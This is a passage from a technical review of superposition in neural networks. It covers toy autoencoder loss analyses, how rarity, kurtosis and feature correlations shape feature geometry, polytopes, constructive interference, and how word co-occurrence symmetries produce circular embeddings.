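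Interference also behaves differently from neural noise. Random spiking varies when an animal sees the same thing twice, so averaging over time or over more neurons reduces it. Interference in the toy autoencoder is the same every time the same features appear, so repeating the input does not reduce it. Poisson noise depends only on the neurons' own firing rates, whereas interference depends on which other features are active, so a change in the data can increase or reduce it even if the network stays the same.

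For the same reason, the formula $d(s)=Np(s)$ does not apply to features in superposition. Ganguli and Simoncelli's theory divides neurons among values that never occur together, since an edge has only one orientation, whereas features in a network can occur in any combination. Their theory also fixes the relative overlap between neighbouring tuning curves in advance, by making the curves narrower where neurons are denser. In superposition, the network has to learn the amount of overlap.

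## Rare and heavy-tailed features

When two features each become half as common, inputs that activate both become a quarter as common. Overlapping directions cause most of their interference on those inputs, so as features become rarer, this interference falls faster than the features' importance. Nearly all the evidence comes from small models, where this tradeoff can be calculated exactly.

### The loss, split by the number of active features

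Take the toy autoencoder with $d$ features, each active independently with probability $p = 1-S$. Any particular set of $k$ features is the active set with probability $p^k(1-p)^{d-k}$, so Elhage and colleagues write the expected loss as

$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{d} p^k(1-p)^{d-k} L_k ,$$

where $L_k$ adds up the expected losses for all possible sets of $k$ active features. As $S$ approaches 1, $p^k$ shrinks faster the larger $k$ is, and only $L_0$ and $L_1$ still matter. $L_0$ is the loss on an empty input, which simply penalises positive biases. $L_1$ is more interesting:

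$$L_1 = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[I_i\big(x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 x_i + b_i)\big)^2\Big] + \sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}\Big[I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i\,x_i + b_j)^2\Big].$$

The first sum is the error on the active feature. The second is the false signal that this feature produces in the readouts of the other features. Because of the ReLU, a term in the second sum is zero if $W_j\cdot W_i$ is negative and $b_j$ is not positive, so negative interference adds no error. A slightly negative bias also cancels small positive overlaps. It lowers the readout of the active feature too, but longer feature directions can make up for that.

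None of this holds when two features are active. Interference then affects the readout of a feature that is present, and a negative contribution makes that readout too small. This error first appears in $L_2$, which is weighted by $p^2$.

How small $p$ must be depends on the number of features. Inputs with two active features are $(d-1)p/(2(1-p))$ times as common as inputs with one. For 20 features at $p=0.01$, this ratio is about 0.1. With 10,000 features at the same $p$, the average input has 100 active features, and inputs with just one practically never occur. So the argument from $L_1$ holds only if the expected number of active features, $dp$, is small, not just $p$.

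### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, a network with one dimension and two equally important features, can be solved by hand. Each feature is active with probability $p$, and when active, its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

Suppose it gives the dimension to feature 1 and drops feature 2. Feature 1 comes back exactly. The best constant guess for feature 2 is its mean, $p/2$, and the expected squared error is its variance:

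$$\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}.$$

Now suppose it stores the two as opposites, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$, and reads them out as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. There is no error unless both are active. If both are, and $x_1$ is the larger, the readouts are $x_1 - x_2$ and 0, so each is wrong by $x_2$. In general each is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two independent uniform values averages $1/6$, which makes the total error $1/3$ when both features are active, and the expected loss

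$$\frac{p^2}{3}.$$

At $p = 0.1$, dropping a feature gives a loss of 0.0308, while sharing gives 0.0033, about a ninth as much. Sharing gives the lower loss whenever $p < 4/7$.

For features that are always 1 when active, the break-even point was one third. It differs because two equal values cancel completely, whereas part of the larger value remains when the values vary. So even in this case, the values a feature takes when active matter as well as its rarity.

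Neither arrangement is necessarily the exact optimum. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the same model without biases and found that the best weights shift smoothly as the features become rarer. When both features are common and important, he found another solution, in which the two weights both equal about $1/\sqrt2$. Both readouts are then the average of the two features. The loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$, which is lower than the $p/3$ from dropping a feature when no bias can supply its mean. The features overlap completely, but this isn't useful superposition because they can't be distinguished.

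### Rarity against importance

Features that differ in importance make the choice less even. If feature 2 has importance $I \le 1$ and feature 1 has importance 1, sharing costs $(1+I)p^2/6$ and dropping feature 2 costs $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. Sharing is better when

$$p < \frac{4I}{2+5I}.$$

With $I = 0.1$, $p$ has to be below 0.16. At $p = 0.01$, a feature is worth storing even if it is only 1/200 as important as the other. For $I$ above 1, the two features swap roles, and the formula holds with $1/I$ in place of $I$.

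Elhage and colleagues mapped these choices in a phase diagram. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the probability $p$ from 1 to 0.01, trained ten models at each point, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The diagram has three regions, in which the second feature is dropped, shares the dimension, or has it to itself. A second diagram, calculated from the losses of the three arrangements, has the same regions. The best arrangement changes abruptly wherever two loss curves cross, as in a first-order phase change. Three features in two dimensions behave similarly, except that there are two ways to share. The extra feature can share a dimension with one of the others, or it can have its own dimension while the other two share.

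In larger models, features gradually begin to share dimensions as they become rarer. With 20 features in 5 dimensions and importances falling as $0.7^i$, the ReLU model stores only the five most important features when every feature is always present, as a linear model would. As the features become rarer, the less important ones begin to share dimensions, at first in antipodal pairs, while the most important keep their own. When features are very rare, all of them share dimensions, and positive overlaps and negative biases appear. A model with 80 features in 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way.

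A later replication, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), used 20 dimensions and between one and eight times as many features, all equally important. With more features per dimension, superposition became dominant at lower sparsity. In the first run, with 20 features for 20 dimensions, 8 per cent of features appeared to be in superposition at $S=0.95$ and 82 per cent at $S=0.99$, although each could have had its own dimension. This happened because training was too short. A rare feature appears in few batches, so its direction gets too few useful updates to be fully learned in a fixed number of training steps. Overlap in a network trained on very sparse data can therefore be a sign that training stopped too early.

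### Polytopes

When all features are equally rare and equally important, their directions form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The length of a feature's direction is close to 1 if the feature is stored and close to 0 if it is dropped, so the sum of the squared lengths roughly counts the stored features. Dividing 30 by this count gives the average number of dimensions per stored feature. As features become rarer, this average stays near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity, rather than falling smoothly.

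The dimensionalities of individual features cluster too:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The formula for $L_1$ suggests why. If a fixed number of features have directions of length 1 and the biases are zero, the first sum is constant. Minimising the second sum then means placing points on a sphere so that few of them lie on the same side. This resembles the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere as they repel one another. Several of the shapes in the table are solutions to that problem.

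A layer with 30 dimensions holds many such shapes at once, each in a subspace at right angles to the others. For example, a triangle and an antipodal pair together fill three dimensions. Each feature in the triangle has a dimensionality of 2/3 and each feature in the pair has 1/2, rather than all five having 3/5. Features in separate subspaces do not interfere, which limits how many interfering features can be active together.

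*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) explains the fractions through the matrix $F = WW^\top$. An eigenspace of $F$ is a set of directions that $F$ stretches by the same factor, its eigenvalue. The paper proves that if the features' dimensionalities add up to the layer's width, each feature must lie within a single eigenspace. When $N$ features of length 1 fill an eigenspace of $r$ dimensions, the eigenvalue is $N/r$ and each feature has a dimensionality of $r/N$. The eigenvalue is $3/2$ for the triangle and 2 for the pair. We should therefore expect simple fractions in any layer that uses all its space and divides it into small groups of equal features. This result doesn't explain why the groups are small, which depends on the loss.

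Elhage and colleagues also varied the frequency of one feature among five represented in two dimensions. When all five are active with probability 0.05, they form a regular pentagon. Making one feature more common moves the others away from it, and making it rarer brings them closer. When it is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution abruptly changes to one that drops it and arranges the other four in two antipodal pairs. In the pentagon, each direction has a positive overlap of 0.31 with both its neighbours, so every active feature causes some false signals. Dropping the fifth feature removes these errors, because two antipodal pairs cause none, and the loss from leaving it out shrinks as it becomes rarer.

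Training often stopped at the worse of the two solutions, so each model was fitted several times and the best fit was kept. Making all the features rarer lets a model represent more of them, but making a single feature rarer can cause the model to stop representing it. This difference matters for real corpora, where thousands of features occur at unequal frequencies.

### From features to neurons

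The basic toy autoencoder is of little use for studying monosemantic neurons, because rotating its hidden layer doesn't change its output. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which gives it a privileged basis. With ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons, every neuron is monosemantic when $p$ is above about 0.5. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features each have their own neuron, and the next three share the other two. Below 0.04, each feature is stored on a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. These results come from the best of 1,000 training runs at each value of $p$, so the pattern in a typical run may be less regular.

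This network has little need for its hidden ReLU and tends to work around it. Another experiment gave the neurons something to compute by training a network to output the absolute value of each feature. It had 40 neurons and 100 features, which took values between $-1$ and 1 when active and had importances falling as $0.8^i$. At $p = 1$ and $p = 0.3$, all the neurons were monosemantic. At 0.1, a few responded weakly to a second feature, and at 0.001, all of them were highly polysemantic. In between, the network had both kinds of neurons, and the monosemantic ones mostly served the most important features. Many neurons responded strongly to one feature and weakly to several others, so their largest activations looked more monosemantic than the rest, as happens with neurons in language models.

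One suggestive observation comes from a real network, the image classifier InceptionV1, where the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth. Elhage and colleagues point out that deeper layers detect more specific things, such as floppy ears instead of edges, and that these are rarer. Rarity could explain the pattern, but many other things also change with depth.

### Kurtosis and the value of sharing

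So far a feature has been either absent or present with a moderate value. A feature can also be present all the time but close to zero, with occasional large values. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, cover both cases with a single statistic, the kurtosis of the feature. They study a network that has to compute a sum of squares,

$$y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2 ,$$

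where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The network has fewer neurons than there are features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the output is the sum of the neurons plus a bias. The features are independent and identically distributed, with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis $\kappa$. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

$$L = (\kappa - 1)\sum_i\big(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2 .$$

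The first sum is the error in the weight that the network gives to each $x_i^2$. The second is interference, which occurs when overlapping directions add products $x_i x_j$ that the target output does not contain. The variance of $x_i^2$ is $\kappa - 1$, so an error in its weight adds more to the loss when the feature has rare, large values. The variance of $x_i x_j$ is 1 whatever the kurtosis, because the two features are independent and rarely take large values together. High kurtosis therefore increases the loss from leaving features out without changing the loss from overlap.

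To find out which features share, one can treat the dimensions as a budget. If the directions always have their best lengths, giving feature $i$ slightly more dimensionality $D_i$ reduces the loss at the rate

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial D_i} = 2\left(\frac{(\kappa-1)\,v_i}{2+(\kappa-3)D_i}\right)^2 .$$

If $\kappa$ is above 3, this rate falls as $D_i$ grows. The first part of a dimension is worth more than the last, so it pays to divide dimensions among several features. If $\kappa$ is below 3, the rate rises, and once a feature has part of a dimension it should have all of it. The optimum for $\kappa > 3$ is that a feature shares when

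$$\frac{2\theta}{\kappa-1} < v_i < \theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is set by the requirement that the dimensionalities add up to the number of neurons. More important features get a dimension each, and less important ones are dropped. At $\kappa \le 3$ the range is empty, and the most important features take all the dimensions.

Making a feature rarer raises its kurtosis. A feature that is nonzero with probability $p$ has a kurtosis of $\kappa_z/p$, where $\kappa_z$ is the kurtosis of its values when active, provided that these average zero. If the active values are uniformly distributed on both sides of zero, the kurtosis is $9/(5p)$, which exceeds 3 when $p < 0.6$. If they are always $+1$ or $-1$, it is $1/p$, which exceeds 3 when $p < 1/3$. A feature can also have high kurtosis without being rare. For example, one that follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, is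 never exactly zero and has a kurtosis of 6. Anything that makes feature values more nearly Gaussian, such as averaging two training examples, should reduce sharing in this model.

A feature can share a dimension over a wide range of importance. In one example, a network has three dimensions for six features, five of them equally important. At $\kappa = 3$, the sixth goes straight from being dropped to having its own dimension as soon as it is more important than the others. At $\kappa = 18$, which corresponds to evenly spread values and $p = 0.1$, it shares a dimension whenever its importance is between about 0.18 and 2.1 times that of the others. Scherlis and colleagues trained such networks, and their results agreed well with the calculated phase diagram. Using a ReLU or the smoother GeLU activation in both the target and the network gave diagrams of the same general shape.

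However, Shi and colleagues warn against carrying the exact threshold over to other models, for reasons like these. The derivation needs squares throughout so that the loss contains no single-feature statistics beyond the fourth moment. It also needs centred features, while those in the toy autoencoder are never negative. In the quadratic model, only the square of an overlap counts, so negative interference is not harmless. The quadratic model's target is also a single number, whereas the autoencoder has to recover each feature separately.

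The two-feature example confirms that the kurtosis threshold of 3 does not carry over. Sharing breaks even in that example at $p = 4/7$, where each feature's kurtosis is only about 2.05. For features that are always 1 when active, the break-even point of one third corresponds to a kurtosis of 1.5. Opposite directions and a ReLU can thus make sharing worthwhile at a kurtosis well below 3, and the break-even kurtosis depends on the whole distribution. The direction of the effect does carry over, since rarer features lead to more sharing in every version that Scherlis and colleagues tested.

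### How much sharing can save

These results show when sharing is better, but not how much better once a layer has many dimensions. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove bounds for a version of the toy autoencoder that replaces the ReLU with an odd power, $t^q$. In this version, all features are equally important, their values are symmetric around zero, and there are no biases. They measure the gain $G$, the difference between the loss of a network that always outputs zero and the loss of the best network.

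With $m$ dimensions and no overlap, the gain is of order $pm$, since the layer can save the cost of $m$ features. A linear network does no better even if its directions overlap. If overlap is allowed and there are more than $m^q$ features, then up to constant factors

$$\min\big(p\,m^q,\; m\,p^{1/q}\big) \;\lesssim\; G \;\lesssim\; p\,m^q .$$

For features rarer than $m^{-q}$, the two bounds agree, and the layer does about as well as one with $m^q$ separate dimensions. With a cubic activation and ten dimensions, that means about a thousand features, each present in fewer than one input in a thousand.

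The power $q$ reduces interference between features. The best available directions overlap by about $1/\sqrt m$. Raising this overlap to the power $q$ shrinks it to $m^{-q/2}$, which adds about $m^{-q}$ to the squared error of each inactive feature. An active feature can therefore disturb $m^q$ others before the total error becomes as large as the feature itself. Because of this limit, once features are rarer than $m^{-q}$, making them rarer still does not let the layer hold more of them.

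For more common features, the bounds are further apart and the correct answer is unknown. Simulations with 6,000 features in 10 and 15 dimensions matched the theory for very rare features but were ambiguous otherwise. Training also seems unlikely to find the best solution. The proof builds its directions using finite-field algebra, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that gradient descent would arrive at anything so structured.

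### Many active features, and the doubt about polytopes

Real inputs presumably have many features active at once, even if each feature is rare. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the ReLU autoencoder on 10,000 equally important and equally common features, with an average of $\bar E = 50$ active at once. When the layer was narrow, the features split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished them. Some had vectors of nearly equal length, and the rest had vectors of almost zero length. Wider layers stored more features, and wide enough layers stored all of them. Every layer stored more features than it had dimensions.

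Guo, Liu and Gore explain the change by comparing two costs. A dropped feature costs an amount proportional to how often it is active, and therefore to $\bar E$. A stored feature suffers interference from about $\bar E$ others, so its cost grows roughly as $\bar E^2$, but it falls in proportion to the width. The two become comparable at a width of the order of

$$m^* \sim \bar E\,\log\frac{d}{\bar E},$$

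which is about 265 dimensions here, up to a constant factor. The trained models followed this scaling. Halving the number of active features roughly halves the loss in a layer far too narrow to store everything, but cuts it to about a quarter in one that is wide enough.

A proof in a simpler setting supports the same conclusion. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives every active feature the value 1 and requires only that the readout be positive for exactly the active features. With suitable feature directions and a small negative bias, this nearly always holds if the active features are random and their expected number is at most of order $m/\log d$. If an adversary chooses the active features, it is guaranteed only for up to about $\sqrt m$ of them, because the adversary can pick features whose interference all has the same sign,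 while interference between random features partly cancels. The number of active features a layer can tolerate therefore depends on which ones occur together, and independent features are a favourable case.

In this regime, Guo and colleagues treat the interference on a feature as random noise, the sum of many small overlaps. This predicts the loss well without specifying any shape, so it no longer helps to think of features as forming pentagons. Guo and colleagues place polytopes in the opposite regime, where there are few active features and few dimensions.

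Elhage and colleagues write that the structure seems "too elegant to be true" and is probably at least partly peculiar to their toy model. The quadratic networks of Scherlis and colleagues support that suspicion, since the features that share dimensions there form one large group instead of many small polytopes. This matters for interpretability because with small groups, one can choose axes so that each neuron mixes only two or three features, while in a large group every neuron mixes many, whichever axes one chooses. The shapes also change when features occur together.

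Language models contain some polytopes, formed by the directions of related categories, but Prieto and colleagues note that these differ from the regular polytopes in the toy autoencoder. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but are much less certain about the geometry.

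## Features that occur together

In the experiments so far, each feature appeared independently of the others, but real features are correlated. Fur and ears appear in the same photographs, "December" and "Christmas" appear in the same paragraphs, and a date that falls on a Monday never falls on a Tuesday. Two equally rare features can interfere on every input that contains either of them, or on none, depending on whether they occur together. Which features share directions therefore depends on these correlations, and if they are strong enough, overlap can even improve the readout.

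### Correlated and anticorrelated sets

Elhage and colleagues trained toy autoencoders on two kinds of feature sets. In a correlated set, the features are either all active or all zero, but the values of the active features are independent. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

The earlier example of two features in one dimension shows what to expect. Suppose each feature is active in a tenth of all inputs, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network can drop one feature, store the two in opposite directions, or merge them in the same direction, so that both readouts return their average. The expected squared errors are:

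| How the features occur | One dropped | Opposite directions | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| Never together | 0.031 | 0 | 0.033 |
| Always together | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.008 |

Giving two features opposite directions causes no error if they never occur together. If they always occur together, it is slightly worse than dropping one of them, because the two partly cancel. Merging them then works best, since the average of the two values is a reasonable estimate of each. Merging has an error of $p/12$, compared with about $p/3$ for the other options.

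With more room, the network can avoid merging features. Elhage and colleagues trained autoencoders with two dimensions on two pairs of features. Partners ended up at right angles when they were correlated and in opposite directions when they were anticorrelated. With three correlated pairs, the network cannot put every pair at right angles and also keep other interference low. The features formed a hexagon with partners side by side, an arrangement that six independent features do not produce. Neighbours in a hexagon overlap positively, so each produces a false signal for the other, but when the neighbours are correlated partners, the feature receiving that signal is active anyway.

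Correlated features merge when there is too little space even for that, though rarer features merge less readily. In the experiment with three pairs, none merged when $p$ was below about 0.05. One pair merged between 0.05 and 0.15, two between about 0.15 and 0.2, and all three above 0.25. For a merged pair $a$ and $b$, the network keeps the principal component $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and loses the difference $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. Above about 0.5, the whole solution was equivalent to principal component analysis. Elhage and colleagues conclude that superposition and principal component analysis are complementary strategies, with rarity favouring superposition and correlation favouring principal component analysis.

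The tendency towards right angles also appeared in a larger model, with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. The directions within each set were nearly orthogonal, and almost all the overlap was between the sets. So a layer can be in superposition as a whole even if the features active on a given kind of input hardly interfere with one another. If real networks behave the same way, principal component analysis could be a sound tool for studying them on narrow classes of input.

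Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, tested the reverse arrangement, in which features in the same group were never active together and the groups were independent of each other. Their toy autoencoder had 40 features in 12 dimensions, split into two groups of 20. Each group had one active feature, chosen at random, in three quarters of inputs and none in the rest. After training, features in the same group overlapped, while features in different groups were always orthogonal. Every feature was equally rare, active in under 4 per cent of inputs, so rarity cannot explain which features overlapped. Huang and Hahn argue that mutual exclusion may be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity. They expect it to be common in language, where, for example, the previous word can only be one word.

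Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons that features share dimensions. They call interference incidental when unrelated features, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, share dimensions because they seldom occur together, and structural when the arrangement reflects a relationship in the data, such as the order of the days of the week. The toy experiments above mostly concern incidental interference.

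### Interference that adds to the signal

Prieto and colleagues argue that the usual account of superposition, in which interference is noise for the ReLU to remove, is incomplete for realistic data. A linear autoencoder shows why. Subtract each feature's average, so that all features are centred on zero, and let $\Sigma$ be their covariance matrix, which records how much each pair varies together. Training turns $P = W^\top W$ into a projection onto the $m$ principal components of $\Sigma$ with the most variance. The entries of $P$ are the overlaps in the earlier readout formula: $P_{ii} = \lVert w_i\rVert^2$, which is at most 1, multiplies the signal, and $P_{ij}$ multiplies the interference from feature $j$. Suppose the data vary along no more than $m$ directions, so that the rank of $\Sigma$ is at most $m$. The projection then leaves every input unchanged, so signal and interference add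 up to exactly $f_i$, and therefore

$$\sum_{j\neq i} P_{ij}\,f_j = (1-P_{ii})\,f_i .$$

The interference supplies exactly the part of the feature that its own direction does not. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

If twelve features, one for each month, follow a cosine of the time of year, $f_k = \cos(\theta - 2\pi k/12)$, they vary along only two directions, because each is a weighted sum of $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. A two-dimensional layer can reconstruct them perfectly by spacing the features' directions evenly around a circle, each with a squared length of $1/6$. Each feature then contributes one sixth of its own reconstruction, and the other eleven contribute the rest.

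This solution also needs much smaller weights. To store a feature and filter out interference with a ReLU, a network needs a direction of length close to 1, so the squared lengths of $d$ stored features add up to

$$\lVert W\rVert_F^2 = \sum_i \lVert w_i\rVert^2 \approx d .$$

For a projection, the same sum is the trace of $P$. A projection onto $m$ dimensions has $m$ eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so

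$$\lVert W\rVert_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}(P) = m .$$

For the twelve months, the total squared weight is 12 for filtering all the features and 2 for the projection. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the projection's total is a tenth of the filtering total. Weight decay, a common training setting that continually shrinks the weights, in effect penalises this total, so it should favour constructive interference, especially when $m$ is much smaller than $d$.

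The covariance of real data is only approximately low in rank, so a projection misses the variance outside its $m$ dimensions. This can produce false signals for absent features, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of them. The two mechanisms can therefore work together, with the directions exploiting the correlations and the ReLU reducing the interference that remains. The correlated pairs of Elhage and colleagues did not show this because, as Prieto and colleagues point out, every principal component of those data carried substantial variance, so a projection could save dimensions only by making the two features in a pair indistinguishable.

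### A bag of words in superposition

Testing this idea requires realistic correlations between known features. Prieto and colleagues obtained them from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took its 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and treated the presence of each word as a feature. Each sample is a bag of words for a block of 20 lines or paragraphs, meaning a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that shows which words occur but not where or how often. They used about 1.6 million samples for training and 180,000 for validation. They used the ReLU autoencoder from the earlier toy experiments and compared it with a linear version as the baseline.

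They first trained both versions on synthetic data with twelve features in a cycle, one for each month. Each sample has a random time of year $\theta$, and month $k$ is present with a probability that rises with $\cos(\theta - 2\pi k/12)$, so neighbouring months often occur together and opposite months rarely do. The linear autoencoder arranged the features in a circle, as did the ReLU autoencoder when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder arranged them in antipodal pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension. The ReLU autoencoder therefore uses constructive interference when it has very few dimensions and filtering when it has more, even on the same data.

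The months in the Wikipedia text also form a circle. January occurs with February and December more often than with August, and principal component analysis of the twelve month features alone puts them in calendar order around the circle. The month directions in a ReLU autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions form the same circle, with words such as "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. A linear decoder recovers the months from the hidden vector with an $R^2$ of 0.98, and no two month directions are orthogonal, so the months meet the definition of linear superposition. However, that definition counts even tiny overlaps, so the score does not show how much the overlaps help recover the months.

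A more direct test compares how well the autoencoder reconstructs a word alone and in context. If interference were only harmful, the reconstruction would be best when no other word is active. For "Beatles", the reconstruction was better in context in 81 per cent of the validation samples that contain the word. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had an $R^2$ above 0.5 in ordinary samples but close to zero when presented alone. The autoencoder reconstructs "Christmas" at only 0.2 of its true value when the word is alone, and related words such as "December" raise that value. When all the months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, as expected for directions spread around a circle.

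Because the autoencoder relies on context, it uses a negative bias to avoid outputting "Christmas" whenever related words appear. This bias makes the reconstruction too small when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context. The benefit of relying on context also depends on new data having the same correlations as the training data.

Word directions also cluster by meaning. In an autoencoder with 200 dimensions, two-dimensional maps of the directions show separate groups for categories such as verbs, proper names and sports. The groups fade by 800 dimensions and return when training includes weight decay, as the argument about weight norms predicts. The evidence is mostly visual, but the clusters appear with three mapping methods. They also appear among words with an $R^2$ below 0.3, which the network has largely failed to store. A word's direction can thus lie near those of related words because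 the network has learned what the word occurs with, even if nothing can reliably recover the word itself.

Different words in one autoencoder can rely on different mechanisms, depending partly on how common they are. Prieto and colleagues also varied the correlations by changing the length of each text sample. With longer samples, fewer principal components account for 95 per cent of the variance, and a linear readout reproduces more of the ReLU autoencoder's output. This supports their explanation, but longer samples also contain more active words, so correlation was not the only thing that changed.

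Clusters and circles appeared again with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The transformer had to list the words that had occurred so far in a passage. This is still a bag-of-words task, so the experiment tests a different architecture more than a different objective.

### Circles without correlations

A circle of directions can come from what the features represent rather than from correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of features. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature records a number that a linear readout can recover, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. Plotting two value-coding features against each other can therefore produce a map or a circle even if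 the network has no superposition.

They demonstrated this with two tasks in which the inputs were uncorrelated. In the first, a network had to predict which of eight compass directions leads from one American city to another. The training pairs came from the 1,000 most populous cities, and no pair appeared more than once. The easiest solution is to learn each city's coordinates and subtract them. A linear probe trained on some of the cities recovered the coordinates of others with an average $R^2$ of 0.98.

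The second task was addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 110 plus 5 is 2. A network can solve it by treating each number as an angle, because the cosines and sines of two angles determine those of their sum:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta .$$

The learned vectors contained such cosines and sines, which form circles when plotted.

Prieto and colleagues tested whether the networks use these values by removing parts of the learned vectors. When they kept only the value-coding directions and replaced the rest, more than 90 per cent of the dimensions, with their averages, accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent on the city task and from 100 to 94 per cent on addition. When they removed the value-coding directions instead, accuracy fell to 22 per cent on the city task and 3 per cent on addition. In these networks, then, the geometry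 comes from the task and not from which inputs occur together.

A circle in a language model could have either origin, or both. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the circle matches the correlations in the data, but a match does not show what the model uses the circle for. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 82 per cent of month questions, such as which month comes six months after August, but the computation at the layer examined did not appear to rely on separate circles for months, weekdays and hours. A circle of months can also be consistent with the idea that each feature has one direction, since compressing twelve such features can produce a circle.

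### Deriving the geometry from word counts

Recent work on word embeddings derives such shapes mathematically. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, $P_{ij}$, and how often each occurs overall, $P_i$ and $P_j$. They combine these into the matrix

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} .$$

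An entry of $M$ is zero if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and about 0.67 if they occur together twice as often as that. The numerator of each entry has the same form as the covariance of two features that mark whether a word is present. Earlier work showed that embedding methods such as word2vec approximately learn the eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

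Suppose that how often two months meet, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. Each row of the $12\times12$ matrix for the months is then the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are sines and cosines, and they come in pairs with equal eigenvalues. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, the strongest pair completes one cycle per year, which gives month $t$ the coordinates

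$$\big(\cos(2\pi t/12),\ \sin(2\pi t/12)\big)$$

up to a common scale. This is a circle. Weaker pairs complete two or more cycles per year and bend the circle into further dimensions. The same reasoning gives an open curve for historical years, which do not wrap around, and slowly varying waves across a map for places.

Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with embeddings from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. Both showed the predicted circle and curve. The curve of years in the Wikipedia embeddings also has kinks at the two world wars, where the data depart from the assumption because Wikipedia discusses those years far more than others. Another feature of the data appeared in Gemma, where the strongest component for American states separated names that the model splits into two pieces, such as "New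 York", from the rest.

The circle does not require the months to occur together. Karkada and colleagues set all 144 month-to-month entries of $M$ to zero, as if the months occurred together only by chance, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the correct order because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but number words were not. In their model of this effect, the seasonal eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing the month-to-month entries makes little difference.

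Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the derivation from shifts to other symmetries. In a smaller Wikipedia corpus, averages that depend only on the distance between months account for 87 per cent of the variation in the months' co-occurrence. They also study the chords in 371 Bach chorales. If chord statistics stay the same under transposition and under a reflection that exchanges major and minor, the theory predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords. The embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The match was 0.91 for ChordBERT, a neural network trained on chord sequences, but this prediction was based on the network's own embeddings instead of counts from the data, so the result supports the symmetry more than the link to the training data.

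These findings agree with Prieto and colleagues' finding that correlations between words can produce circles through something close to principal component analysis. Karkada and colleagues cite that work as related evidence, but their explanation differs in two ways. First, the months' own correlations may be unnecessary, because the rest of the vocabulary carries the same information. Second, the circle depends on compression in an autoencoder but not in a word embedding model. An autoencoder has to return each word separately, so with enough dimensions it makes the months orthogonal and the circle disappears. A word embedding model has to reproduce $M$ itself, so extra dimensions preserve the circle.

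### Language models and untied weights

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, analyse how language models learn to predict the next word, using one set of vectors for words and another for the contexts that precede them. They find that training approximately factors a centred matrix recording which words follow which contexts. The matrix's main components separate categories such as plants and animals. Like the word-embedding results, this traces geometry to co-occurrence, but the matrix records only whether a word ever follows a context, not how often. The theory also lets training choose each context's vector freely and assumes at least as many dimensions as words, so it leaves out the bottleneck that the autoencoder results depend on.

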